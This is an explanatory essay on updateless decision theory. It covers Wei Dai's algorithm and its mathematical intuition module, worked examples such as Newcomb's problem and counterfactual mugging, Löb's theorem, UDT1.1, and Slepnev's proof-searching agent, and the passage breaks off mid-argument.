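# Updateless decision theory and the mathematical intuition module

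## Agents whose own decisions are mathematical facts

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a family of theories of rational choice that differ from their rivals in how they treat observations. An updateless agent chooses the output, or the complete plan of outputs, that is best according to its initial weighting of possible worlds, without first discarding the worlds that its observations rule out. Wei Dai described the idea in 2009 for an agent that is itself a computer program. Such an agent can reason about its own choice as it would about any other program's output, by asking what follows mathematically if the program returns one value rather than another.

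The theory came out of a few months of argument on LessWrong, a discussion site that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in February 2009. Yudkowsky had been sketching a "timeless decision theory", in which an agent chooses as though it determines the output of its computation everywhere that computation runs, but he didn't publish the full account, *Timeless Decision Theory*, until 2010. In March 2009 Vladimir Nesov posted a puzzle called *Counterfactual Mugging*. Dai saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish soon, so on 13 August he posted *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which combined ideas from these discussions with some of his own. The name "updateless" came later. Some of the theory is older. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* lists a 2006 email that Dai later called "proto-UDT".

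### A program inside a program

Let U be a program that stands for the whole world and returns a number, the utility, which measures how good the outcome is by the agent's standards. Somewhere in its run U calls a second program A, the agent, and uses whatever A returns. Suppose U returns 10 if A returns 1, and 5 if A returns 2. Neither program has any random input. Then A returns one particular value, and that it does so is a fact of the same kind as 7 × 8 being 56. Anyone with both source codes and enough patience could work out A's value, and with it U's, before either program ran. (The letters A and U will serve both for the programs and for the values they return.)

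But A still has to choose, which means comparing what U would return under each option. Suppose that A in fact returns 1. The same program run on the same input can't return anything else, so considering what U would have returned if A had returned 2 means supposing that a false mathematical statement is true. Philosophers call a counterfactual whose "if" part is logically impossible a counterpossible. Ordinary counterfactuals are easier to handle because their "if" parts are consistent. For example, we can suppose that this morning's train left late without contradicting ourselves.

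Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, point out that every decision procedure embedded in a world faces this question, even though it looks ill-defined at first glance. People do seem able to reason about some counterpossibles. A programmer can describe how encryption on the internet would fail if P equalled NP (roughly, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve), and that description would still look right after somebody proved that P and NP differ. As of their paper, nobody had a formal method for evaluating such conditionals that a decision theory could use.

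The standard formal way to work out what would happen if an agent acted differently is to draw a diagram of what causes what, find the node for the agent's action, cut the arrows leading into it, and set its value. Soares and Fallenstein object that it may be unclear where to draw the node, especially for an agent spread over several machines, and that cutting arrows misses connections that are logical rather than causal. Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. A causal reasoner treats its twin's probability of cooperating, p, as fixed, and finds that cooperating is worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1. It therefore defects, its twin does the same, and each gets 1 instead of 2. Many decision theorists consider defection rational even against a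 perfect copy, since it yields more whatever the copy does. Soares and Fallenstein disagree, because one copy cannot defect while the other cooperates.

In Dai's post, the consequences of a choice include its effects on any program logically tied to the agent's, of which an exact copy is the simplest case. Another such program might be written quite differently but always give the same output, or it might return only the first bit of that output.

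### Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging

This literature relies mainly on two decision problems. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the older one in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty otherwise.

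| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given the act. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing yields $990,000 on average and two-boxing $11,000, so the theory recommends one-boxing, as it would for any accuracy above 50.05%. Causal decision theory counts only what the act causes. The choice can't change whether the money is in the box, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way, so the theory recommends two-boxing.

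The usual argument against the causal answer is that one-boxers end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal theorists reply that the problem happens to reward irrationality. Some add that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box in advance, even though one-boxing itself is a mistake.

Newcomb's problem can be written as a program U in which the predictor works by running the agent's program, A. U calls A twice, first to decide whether to fill the box and then to see which boxes the agent takes. U returns 1,000,000 if A returns "one box" and 1,000 if A returns "two boxes". The other two outcomes in the table cannot occur, whatever A returns, so an agent that compares only the possible outputs of A takes one box.

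Nesov's counterfactual mugging is harder to accept. Omega, a predictor of perfect honesty, says that it has tossed a fair coin and that the coin came up tails. It asks for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have handed over $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. The agent hears of the arrangement only now, and will never meet Omega again. Seen from before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

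½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Seen from after the toss, paying simply loses $100. The post rules out any binding promise made in advance, so only the agent's way of thinking stands between Omega and the money. (Dai's version swaps the coin's sides. Joshua Von Korff had already devised a similar problem, as the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported in 2007.)

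Under both causal and evidential theory, the agent refuses. By the time it decides, it knows that the coin landed tails, so it gives probability zero to the outcome in which it receives the $10,000. Yet under both theories it would agree to pay if asked early enough. Decision theorists call this kind of conflict between what an agent would commit to and what it later does dynamic inconsistency. How early depends on the theory. In the version on LessWrong's reference page on UDT, Omega predicts by scanning the agent and simulating it. An evidential agent agrees at any time before it learns how the coin fell, provided it regards its own choice as correlated with the simulation's. A causal agent agrees only before the scan, because after that nothing it does can affect the simulation. Both verdicts assume that the agent gives no weight to the possibility that it is itself the simulation. An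 agent that does give this possibility weight can find reason to pay under either theory.

The updateless agent pays because it never renormalises its weights onto the tails branch, so the $4,950 is still the relevant figure. Timeless decision theory, which is distinct from UDT, gives no clear verdict here, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*.

Commenters on Nesov's post soon proposed "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to exactly those agents who would have refused to pay Omega. Let p be the initial probability of meeting No-mega, and 1 − p that of meeting Omega. A policy of paying then has an expected value of $4,950 × (1 − p), and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $10,000 × p, so paying is better only while p is below about one third. An updateless agent that meets Omega cannot then ignore No-mega, because that would be updating. This seems a fair point about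 what UDT claims. Whether UDT recommends paying depends on the agent's initial probabilities, and Nesov's problem implicitly assumes that p is close to zero.

### Being unsure about mathematics

Before the toss, the agent in Nesov's problem is missing a fact about the world. Agents can also be missing mathematical facts. Someone who has never looked up the millionth digit of pi might reasonably give each of the ten possibilities a probability of one in ten. But the digit follows from the definition of pi, and the standard rules of probability require an agent to assign probability 1 to anything that follows logically from what it accepts. An agent that meets this requirement is logically omniscient, meaning it has already drawn every consequence of its beliefs. No person or physical computer is logically omniscient. Our uncertainty about the digit is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty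 about a statement that mathematics already makes true or false but that we have not worked out.

A program that reasons about itself can compare its options using evidential decision theory only if it is unsure which one it will choose. To evaluate an act, it needs the probability of an outcome given that act, which is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the act. A logically omniscient program with access to its own source code would assign probability 0 to every act except the one it will take, so the division would be undefined for every alternative.

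Dai's post described the handling of logical uncertainty as an open problem. It worked around the problem by assuming a "mathematical intuition" subroutine that supplies beliefs about the likely consequences of each output, without specifying how the subroutine works. Six years later, Soares and Fallenstein still knew of no satisfactory theory of how it could work.

### Proof, truth and "if"

One response is to avoid probabilities and have the agent rely only on what it can prove. For that it needs a formal system T, which is a fixed list of axioms and rules of inference. The usual choice is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe the natural numbers with addition, multiplication and the principle of induction. Numbers can encode programs, so PA can express statements like "A returns 1". A proof in T is a finite list of statements, each either an axiom or derived from earlier statements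 by one of the rules, so a machine can check it. If a program halts, PA can prove what it returns, because a step-by-step record of the run can serve as the proof.

T is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. A sound system is always consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true. But a consistent system can be unsound. For example, suppose we add to PA the false axiom that PA proves 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that the enlarged system is still consistent, assuming that PA is, so an agent that relied on it would never derive a contradiction from the false axiom.

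The meaning of "if" in formal logic creates a further problem for an agent weighing its options. Logicians use material implication, in which "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. This is because "every number divisible by 4 is even" should be true of all numbers, including 3, so "if 3 is divisible by 4, then 3 is even" should count as true. But if A takes one box in Newcomb's problem, then "if A takes both boxes, U is 1,000" and "if A takes both boxes, U is 50 million" are both true, because A does not take both boxes. Truth alone therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer the sensible conditional.

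A procedure that judges actions by what it can prove about them can pick the wrong one. Soares and Fallenstein describe a world where the actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and a program that always returns Low. PA proves that this program does not return Med, and therefore that "if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3". A procedure that looks for an action with a provable outcome of 3, and tries Med before High, will pick Med as the program's best option. A proof about an agent's own action is spurious when it holds only because the agent does not take that action. Spurious proofs are the main danger for Vladimir Slepnev's agent, which searches for proofs.

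### Löb's theorem

Gödel showed how to code proofs as numbers, and with that coding arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs. Write Prf(φ) for the arithmetical statement that T proves φ. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence that asserts its own provability: is it provable or not? Martin Löb's answer, three years later, was a general theorem, which holds for PA and for stronger systems of the same kind:

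*If T proves "Prf(φ) implies φ", then T proves φ.*

Henkin's sentence is therefore provable, and true. Mathematicians who work in PA believe that whatever it proves is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains a surprising consequence of the theorem, which is that PA can prove an instance of this belief, "if PA proves φ, then φ", only when it already proves φ. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* describes this as a problem of self-trust. PA may well be sound, but proofs in PA cannot use its soundness as a general premise.

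This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this strength proves its own consistency. Suppose that T proves "Prf(φ) implies φ" but does not prove φ.

1. Since T does not prove φ, adding "not φ" to T as an axiom produces no contradiction. Call the enlarged system T′. It is consistent.
2. T′ contains "Prf(φ) implies φ" and also "not φ", so it proves "not Prf(φ)", the statement that T does not prove φ.
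3. By the reasoning of the first step, which T′ can itself carry out, that statement amounts to saying that T′ is consistent.

So T′ is consistent and proves its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids. The supposition was wrong, and T does prove φ.

Löb's theorem has odd results for agents that act on proofs. For example, a program A might return 1 if T proves "A returns 1", and return 2 otherwise. (No ordinary program can always determine whether a proof exists, but this example assumes that A can.) T can prove from A's source code alone that if "A returns 1" is provable in T, then A returns 1. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that A returns 1, so A does return 1. This argument doesn't use U, so A would return 1 even if that were the worst thing it could do.

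### Inference system and decision rule

That program has no place where its preferences could enter. In 2012 Nesov described the usual design of updateless agents as having two parts. The first is an inference system with a purely epistemic role, which is to supply beliefs or proven facts about what would follow from each action. Nesov called it "disinterested". Given the same question about the same programs, it returns the same answer whether the agent wants U to be high or low. The second part is a decision rule that depends on preferences. It searches the inference system's output for statements that link actions to utilities, and uses them to pick an action. In Wei Dai's algorithm, the first part is the mathematical intuition module. In other designs, it is a search for proofs or an oracle that reports whether a proof exists.

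Textbook decision theory similarly separates probabilities from utilities, and there the separation rarely causes difficulty. A weather forecast, for example, does not depend on whether the person listening takes an umbrella. But the inference system of an updateless agent reasons about a program that includes the decision rule that will use the system's answer. A different answer may lead the rule to a different action, and which action A takes is one of the facts the inference system was reasoning about.

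## Wei Dai's algorithm and its mathematical intuition module

Dai's 2009 agent uses a subroutine call to separate inference from decision. *Towards a New Decision Theory* asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, A, and receives a bit string, x, containing all its memories and sensor data. It must return a string, y. The algorithm can't choose y by simply running A, because the question is what A should be. So Dai has the algorithm consider what would follow if A, given x, returned one string rather than another.

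### The consequences of an output

Dai first considers programs purely as mathematical objects. If A returns y on input x, any program that calls A with x will receive y and continue running. An agent that knows the program's code can trace what happens next, and Dai calls these effects the computational consequences of y. The logical consequences of y also include effects on programs that never call A but call another subroutine whose output is logically related to A's.

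Computational consequences are comparatively easy to find, since the call to A is in the code. To find logical consequences, the agent has to notice that two pieces of code are related. No algorithm can do this reliably for all programs, by Rice's theorem, which covers every non-trivial question about what a program computes rather than how it is written. Dai replied to a commenter on *Towards a New Decision Theory* that an AI has to answer such questions anyway, using methods that are sometimes wrong, and therefore needs a way to handle mathematical uncertainty.

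The physical world is one more program that runs A. To allow for universes that no program could compute, Dai also speaks more generally of a mathematical object with A embedded in it. A preference about what happens in the universe then becomes a preference about how a certain program runs. Dai considered translating human preferences faithfully into this form a second major open problem, alongside logical uncertainty.

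### The algorithm step by step

In the small examples so far, the world program U returned a utility directly. Dai keeps the two apart. His agent comes with a list of world programs, here W₁, W₂ and so on, and a utility function U that scores how they run. An execution history Eᵢ is a complete record of one run of Wᵢ. U gives a number to every combination E = (E₁, E₂, …) that contains one history for each program. On receiving x, the agent does the following:

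1. For each possible output y, it asks the mathematical intuition module for a probability distribution P_y over the combinations E. P_y(E) is the probability that the world programs run in that combination if A returns y on input x.
2. It multiplies the utility of each combination by its probability and adds up the results, which gives EU(y) = Σ P_y(E) U(E).
3. It returns the y for which this sum is highest.

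Dai described the search as brute force only for simplicity, and expected a real agent to do something cleverer. He also called the use of expected utility a temporary placeholder. The usual arguments for maximising expected utility concern uncertainty about the world, and Dai did not know whether they also apply to uncertainty about mathematics. Yudkowsky congratulated him in the comments on finding a reflectively consistent decision algorithm, meaning one that would not replace itself. Dai answered that he hadn't found one yet, because the proposal had "huge gaps that need to be filled".

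An agent may also be unsure which program its universe is. One might expect the module to supply those probabilities too, but in Dai's design they belong to the preferences. If the agent's concern for what happens in one program does not depend on what happens in the others, its utility function splits into a weighted sum:

U(E) = w₁u₁(E₁) + w₂u₂(E₂) + …

The weights w₁, w₂, … function as a prior probability distribution over worlds, but they are part of the agent's preferences, and no observation changes them. The general form of U also allows preferences that no such weights can express. For example, an agent might want at least one of two possible worlds to contain music, and care very little whether both do.

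This leaves the module with logical uncertainty alone, since each Wᵢ is a definite program.

Dai came to this arrangement through the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. Dai wrote in the comments that if this is so, he could not see what consequences a choice could have except logical ones. *Towards a New Decision Theory* recommends this "Level 4 Multiverse" as the default setting for a decision theory, on the grounds that nobody can rule it out. The agent would then have preferences over all of mathematics, perhaps as a ranking of sentences in formal set theory, and would try to improve the parts that depend on its decisions and that it can reason about. A reader who rejects Tegmark's hypothesis can still use the algorithm with a short list of world programs, as the worked examples do.

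### Deciding without updating

Step 1 has no rule for revising the weights after receiving x, and the agent can usually do without one. Suppose that U splits into a weighted sum as above. Some world programs never call A with input x, and their runs do not depend logically on what A returns for x. Such a program adds the same amount to EU(y) whatever y is, so the agent can leave it out of the comparison. A Bayesian would also set the weights of these programs to zero and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. But rescaling multiplies every option's score by the same positive number, so it does not change which option comes first. The updateless agent therefore chooses what the Bayesian would choose, as long as the worlds that x rules out are independent of A's output on x.

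Dai illustrates this with an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. A program draws the balls one at a time. Before each draw it calls A with the list of colours so far, and it takes the number r that A returns as A's probability that the next ball is red. The score changes by log₂ r if the ball is red and by log₂(1 − r) if it is white. Both logarithms are zero or negative, and a confident mistake lowers the score sharply. The agent wants the highest average score over all 10! (3,628,800) orders in which the balls can come out.

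Consider what A should return after one red ball. Half of the orders begin with red, and only these ever call A with the input "red". In the other half A receives different inputs, so its output for "red" leaves their scores alone. Among the orders that do begin with red, the next ball is red in four cases out of nine. The output r therefore adds an amount proportional to

(4/9) log₂ r + (5/9) log₂(1 − r),

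which is highest at r = 4/9. A Bayesian gets the same answer by noting that four of the nine remaining balls are red. In general, the best output is the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left. In the sample run that Dai prints, the balls come out red, red, white, white, red, red, red and then white three times. The predictions run from 0.5 through 0.444 and 0.375 down to 0 once the red balls are gone, and the final score is about −7.98. Any other order would have given the same total. There are 252 possible sequences of colours, these predictions give each of them a probability of 1/252, and log₂(1/252) is about −7.98.

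Dai adds that A could approximate the right predictions without deducing them. It could generate random functions from histories to predictions and compute the average score of each until it found a good one. This shortcut compares complete policies, although the 2009 algorithm, as specified, chooses one output at a time.

The agent differs from the Bayesian when a world that x rules out still depends on A's output for x. Dai credited Nesov with using this to solve counterfactual mugging, and claimed only to have stated the idea more clearly. Gary Drescher pointed out in the same discussion that his book *Good and Real* had argued for keeping the original coin-flip probabilities in a similar case.

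Not updating also has a consequence for agents with many copies that Yudkowsky called "a huge bullet to bite". Suppose a coin is tossed. On tails, you wake in a red room. On heads, one copy of you wakes in a red room and a googolplex of other copies (1 followed by a googol of zeros) wake in green rooms. You see red. If you think of yourself as a random pick from all the copies, you should be nearly certain that the coin landed tails, since on heads you would almost surely have seen green. But an updateless agent's output on seeing red determines what one copy does in each of two equally weighted worlds, so the agent acts as though tails had a probability of one half.

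### Counterfactual mugging, worked through

Dai's version of counterfactual mugging puts the request for payment on heads. With the names adapted to the notation used here, the world program is roughly this:

```
def W(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "heads" and A("heads") == "give":
        balance = balance - 100
    if coin == "tails" and predict(A, "heads") == "give":
        balance = balance + 10000
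    return balance
```

The agent's utility is the average of the final balances for heads and tails, so the coin's probability of one half is part of the agent's preferences and stays at one half when A receives the input "heads". The agent is not asked for anything in the tails run, but that run calls a predictor that tries to work out what A returns on "heads", so the agent cannot treat the tails run as independent of its choice.

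How strongly A's choice and the prediction are connected depends on the predictor's code, so A needs the module to estimate it. Let p be the probability the module assigns to the predictor outputting "give" if A gives, and q the probability it assigns to the same output if A refuses.

| A's output on "heads" | Balance after heads | Expected balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| give | 0 | 100 + 10,000p | 50 + 5,000p |
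| refuse | 100 | 100 + 10,000q | 100 + 5,000q |

Giving is better when 5,000(p − q) is more than 50, that is, when p exceeds q by more than 0.01. With a perfect predictor, p is 1 and q is 0. Giving is then worth $5,050 and refusing $100, and the difference of $4,950 is the value of the paying policy in Nesov's version. If the predictor is equally accurate about givers and refusers, an accuracy of just over 50.5% is enough. If the module finds no connection between the prediction and A's output, p equals q and the agent keeps its $100.

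The module's estimate of p − q therefore determines the agent's choice, and it is the only quantity in the example that Dai did not show how to compute. He wrote that the agent would need to look inside the predictor's code, which he left out.

The person who writes W also solves part of the decision problem. Dai raised this point against a commenter who proposed to represent Omega by a special "oracle" call. He replied that if formalizing a problem takes real effort, the person doing it may be solving most of the problem that the AI was supposed to solve. A milder version of this objection applies to the mugging program, since its author had to decide that the tails run would call the predictor on the input "heads". Dai intended a real agent to care about all possible world programs and to find out from x which of them call it. A person would then no longer have to formalize the problem,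 but the module would have to work out much more.

### Choosing a whole policy: UDT1.1

In February 2010 Dai published a correction, *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*. The 2009 algorithm looks for the best output for the input it has received. Dai had assumed that if each run of the program did this while accounting for its logical ties to the other runs, together they would carry out the best overall policy. He then found a game in which this doesn't seem to happen.

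Omega copies an agent and shows one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy must pick left or right without communicating. Each gets $10 if their picks differ and nothing otherwise.

The copy that sees 1 has to estimate how likely the program is to return "right" on input 2 if it returns "left" on input 1, and how likely it is to return "left" on input 2 if it returns "right" on input 1. The two cases are symmetric, so there is no evident reason for the module's estimates to differ. Left and right then come out equally good, and the copy that sees 2 reaches the same tie. If the program breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, both copies go left and get nothing. The strength of the link the module assigns between the two runs doesn't matter, because the same link applies to both options.

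The corrected version, UDT1.1, considers every mapping f from inputs to outputs that it might implement and finds the best one, f*, before using its input. It then outputs what f* prescribes for that input. In the copying game there are four mappings. Two send both copies the same way and earn nothing, and the other two send them different ways and earn $20 in total. The program still has to break the tie between these two, but both copies now break it the same way, so they choose the same mapping. If that mapping is "left on 1, right on 2", the first copy goes left and the second goes right.

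McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out both versions formally. In the 2009 version, now called UDT1, the module is a function M that takes an input x, an output y and a combination of histories E, and returns a probability. For each x and y these probabilities add up to 1, and the agent maximises Σ M(x, y, E) U(E). In UDT1.1 the module takes a whole mapping in place of the input and output, and the agent maximises

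EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

where the sum runs over all combinations E. Since x appears nowhere in this formula, the agent can do the calculation once, before it observes anything. If it remembers f*, it never has to calculate an expected utility again. But the search can be enormous. An agent with two possible outputs and only 20 possible inputs has 2²⁰ mappings to compare, which is more than a million.

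McAllister's definition of UDT1, the 2009 algorithm, allows a module that breaks the symmetry. Such a module could predict that the copies will differ if the program returns "left" on 1 and match if it returns "right", and predict that they will match if it returns "left" on 2 and differ if it returns "right". The copy that sees 1 would then go left, the other would go right, and the module's predictions about what the copies actually do would be correct. Some UDT1 agents therefore win the game, so the fault may lie with the module rather than the algorithm. But the module's designer would have had to put the answer in by hand, and nobody has shown that a module built on general principles would arrive at it. UDT1.1 doesn't need such a module, which I would count as a real improvement.

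LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example with asymmetric options. We toss a coin, show it to the agent, and let it choose between $10 and $20. We also simulate what it would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose that a UDT1 agent's module gives probability c to the simulated choice being $10, whatever the agent itself chooses. Then asking for $10 is worth 10c and asking for $20 is worth 20(1 − c), so the agent asks for $10 if c is above two thirds. If it asks for $10 whichever way the coin lands, the simulated choice is also $10, as it expected. A UDT1.1 agent directly compares the mappings from coin results to choices, and always asks for $20.

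### What kind of probability is P_y?

McAllister's definition requires very little of the module. Its outputs must be non-negative and add up to 1, so a module that returned random non-negative numbers, scaled to add up to 1, would qualify. The module doesn't need access to the full source code of the world programs, provided that it has enough information to estimate how they would run. Several people later proposed ways to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that might serve as a module, but Dai's post doesn't specify what the module would have to compute.

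The obvious candidate is a conditional probability. The module would hold one distribution P over mathematical facts, including facts about A, and would compute

P_y(E) = P(E and A(x) = y) / P(A(x) = y).

*Updateless Decision Theory* presents the theory as evidential decision theory that conditions on the agent's action but not on its observations. It also quotes the researcher Nate Soares, who recalled that Dai was "holding out for" an account of counterpossibles based on evidential-style conditioning with logical uncertainty.

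This again works only while the module is uncertain about what A will return, and even then it may mislead the agent. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent who can take either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that a rational agent took the $1, we should suspect that she had a good reason, such as a man nearby who pays $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she had taken the $1 in the actual situation, she would just have been poorer. A module that conditions on an output to which it assigns very low probability could make the same mistake, by inferring that the world is one where that output makes sense.

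Another reading takes P_y(E) to be the probability that the statement "if A returns y, then the histories are E" is true, with "if" as material implication. The module could then assign a value to P_y(E) even when it gives zero probability to A returning y. But the values for all the possible histories can add up to more than 1, where McAllister requires exactly 1. Suppose that A returns y with probability 0.1, and that in this case E and E′ are equally likely and the only possibilities. The conditional probability of each is 0.5. The statement "if A returns y, then E" is false only when A returns y and E does not happen, which has a probability of 0.05, so the statement has a probability of 0.95. The same is true for E′, so the two values add up to 1.9. As y becomes less likely, both values approach 1, whatever E and E′ contain.

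The module's treatment of correlations also matters for the smoking lesion problem, a standard objection to evidential decision theory. In this problem, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion of the arteries causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, even though abstaining would not prevent cancer. AlephNeil (2010) argues in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* that UDT recommends smoking. Omega's prediction depends on the player's source code, whereas the lesion supposedly interferes with that code before the player has any control over it. On AlephNeil's account, UDT discards this supposed correlation from the start. One commenter liked the post but thought that reframing the problem to get the correct answer "seems like cheating". The criticism has some merit, because the recommendation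 to smoke follows if the module counts only what depends on A's output, and McAllister's definition does not include that restriction.

Soares and Fallenstein consider replacing conditional probabilities with a diagram like the ones causal decision theorists use, except that the agent's algorithm has its own node, with arrows to every action the algorithm determines. To evaluate an output y, one sets this node to y and follows the arrows. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, this changes both players' actions together, so the agent cooperates.

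But someone has to draw the diagram, and Soares and Fallenstein ask how the agent would recognise its own algorithm in an opponent whose code is in another programming language or deliberately obscure. They also imagine an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, which requires an extra node for the random element. And no one has a rule for how a change in one mathematical fact should spread to others, such as the outputs of agents that rely on an imperfect model of A. Dai left much the same questions to his module.

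### Does the agent have to suppose something impossible?

One possible way out is to deny that the agent needs to suppose a mathematical falsehood. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggested this for functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT in which the agent asks which output of its decision function would be best. (Yudkowsky and Soares list Dai's post among FDT's forerunners, and say in a footnote that they prefer to formalise FDT with policies, as UDT1.1 does.) In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz finds it unclear why the agent should suppose that a function returns something it does not return. The agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses y in this problem. Such agents are possible even if the one doing the supposing isn't among them, so the supposition contradicts no mathematics.

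Yudkowsky and Soares had already considered a similar idea. Their variant theory, FDT′, has an agent with decision function d go through a list of other functions, ask how well it would do if it used each of them instead of d, and imitate the best. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has predicted the output of d. If the agent imagines that it uses a one-boxing function while the predictor still predicts d, its imagined choice has no effect on the contents of the box. For the choice to have an effect, the agent must imagine that everything that predicts d behaves as if d took one box. That means asking what would happen if d returned a different output from the one it actually returns, which is the question FDT′ was meant to avoid.

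I don't think this reply fully answers Schwarz. If the predictor scans whoever stands in front of the boxes, then in a world where I am a different kind of agent, it would have scanned that agent and made a different prediction. Every program in that world still returns the output it mathematically must. Supposing that I am a different kind of agent contradicts only my knowledge of which program I am, and ordinary counterfactuals contradict known facts too.

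The reply is stronger where the connection is purely mathematical. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which may differ in design but give the same answers in arithmetic. Suppose another program, written independently, happens to compute the same function as A. If the agent had been a different program, the independently written one would still have had the same code and returned the same output. So an agent that adopts Schwarz's supposition and changes nothing else will treat the other program's choice as fixed, as a causal decision theorist would.

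This matches Dai's distinction between the two kinds of consequence. Where a world program calls A by name, we can replace A with a program that returns y and run the result, without supposing anything impossible. For a logical consequence, there is no call to replace. We would have to find every piece of code related to A and decide what to put in its place, which again raises Soares and Fallenstein's problem of recognising an algorithm that appears in a different form. So Schwarz's proposal avoids impossible suppositions for the first kind of consequence, but for logical consequences it needs an account of what else should change along with the agent.

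The two suppositions can also lead to different choices, and Schwarz thinks that his gives the better ones. In his example, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that they would make his life miserable, but he greatly values existing, even miserably. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory's output had been "don't", his father would probably have remained childless and he would never have been born. So under functional decision theory, he should have children and be miserable. If he supposed only that he himself was the kind of person who declines, his father's choice would stay the same. For Schwarz, this counts against extending a supposition about one's own choice to everyone who computes the same function. But the same extension lets an agent cooperate with its twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma,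 so anyone who accepts that result but rejects the one about children has to say whose choices the supposition should cover.

Schwarz also questions whether anyone can usefully suppose an impossibility. Mathematicians do it in proofs by contradiction, where they accept whatever follows from the supposition. An agent that reasoned this way could conclude that if it took both boxes in Newcomb's problem, the opaque box would be empty, would contain a million dollars, and would contain a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An agent also needs answers only to narrow questions, such as how a given predictor's output would change. The comparison with the twin prime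 conjecture seems apt for Dai's module as long as the module has not worked out what A returns. It is less helpful once the module has done so, since nobody yet knows whether the conjecture is true.

Schwarz also argues that an agent's probabilities would stop being probabilities under such a supposition. The agent presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that the supposition is false, so it would be certain of some premises but not of what follows from them. Dai's algorithm can still run, because step 2 needs only numbers that add up to 1 over the combinations of histories, and McAllister's M need not extend to a coherent set of beliefs about arithmetic. But theorems that derive expected utility maximisation from simpler principles assume coherent probabilities, and Schwarz doubts Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that they can use one for their theory. This makes Dai's description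 of expected utility as a placeholder more important than it may first seem.

Finally, Schwarz asks whether, when we suppose that the function returns y in one problem, we may hold its outputs in other problems fixed. If not, the theory will sometimes recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act elsewhere. This question arises for UDT1 in the copying game, where the agent has to guess what returning "left" on input 1 implies about its output on input 2. In UDT1.1, the mapping f settles the question by specifying the program's output on every input, so the module only has to estimate how the rest of the world would run.

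## Slepnev's agent that searches for proofs

About a year after Dai's post, Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who writes on LessWrong as cousin_it, replaced the mathematical intuition module with a search for proofs. His post, *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), describes an agent simple enough to write in any ordinary programming language. Slepnev claimed credit only for the formalization. He said it built on Vladimir Nesov's idea of "ambient control", which built on UDT, which built on Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory.

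In this design neither A nor U takes any input, and A returns a whole number that stands for an action. A has the source code of both programs, a formal system T such as PA, and a fixed number N. It then does the following:

1. It goes through every proof in T of length up to N.
2. It notes each theorem of the form "A() = a implies U() = u", where a is an action and u is a number.
3. It returns the action from the theorem with the highest u.

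The "implies" is material implication. If the search finds no theorem of this form, A needs a default. Slepnev suggested in the comments that it could act at random or return zero.

A takes no input, so it has no observations to update on. It can still handle problems with observations, such as counterfactual mugging, if it returns a policy.

### The agent on Newcomb's problem

Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem is three lines long. An output of 1 means taking only the opaque box, and 2 means taking both.

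```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if A() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if A() == 2 else 0)
```

As before, U runs A twice, in the second line to make the prediction and in the last line to see what A takes.

If A() = 1 (one-boxing), the test "A() == 2" fails both times, so box2 is 1,000,000 and the last line adds nothing to it. T therefore proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 1,000,000". If A() = 2, the test succeeds both times, so box2 is 0 and the last line returns 0 + 1,000. T therefore proves "A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000". Both proofs are short, and neither requires analyzing how A works.

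If A finds only these theorems, it returns 1. But could it also find a proof of "A() = 2 implies U() = 5,000,000"? That statement is true if A one-boxes, because its "if" part is then false. One commenter argued that A will one-box anyway, and a shorter version of the argument goes as follows. Let "A() = a implies U() = u" be the theorem that A acts on.

- A returns a, and T can prove this from a record of A's run. So T proves U() = u.
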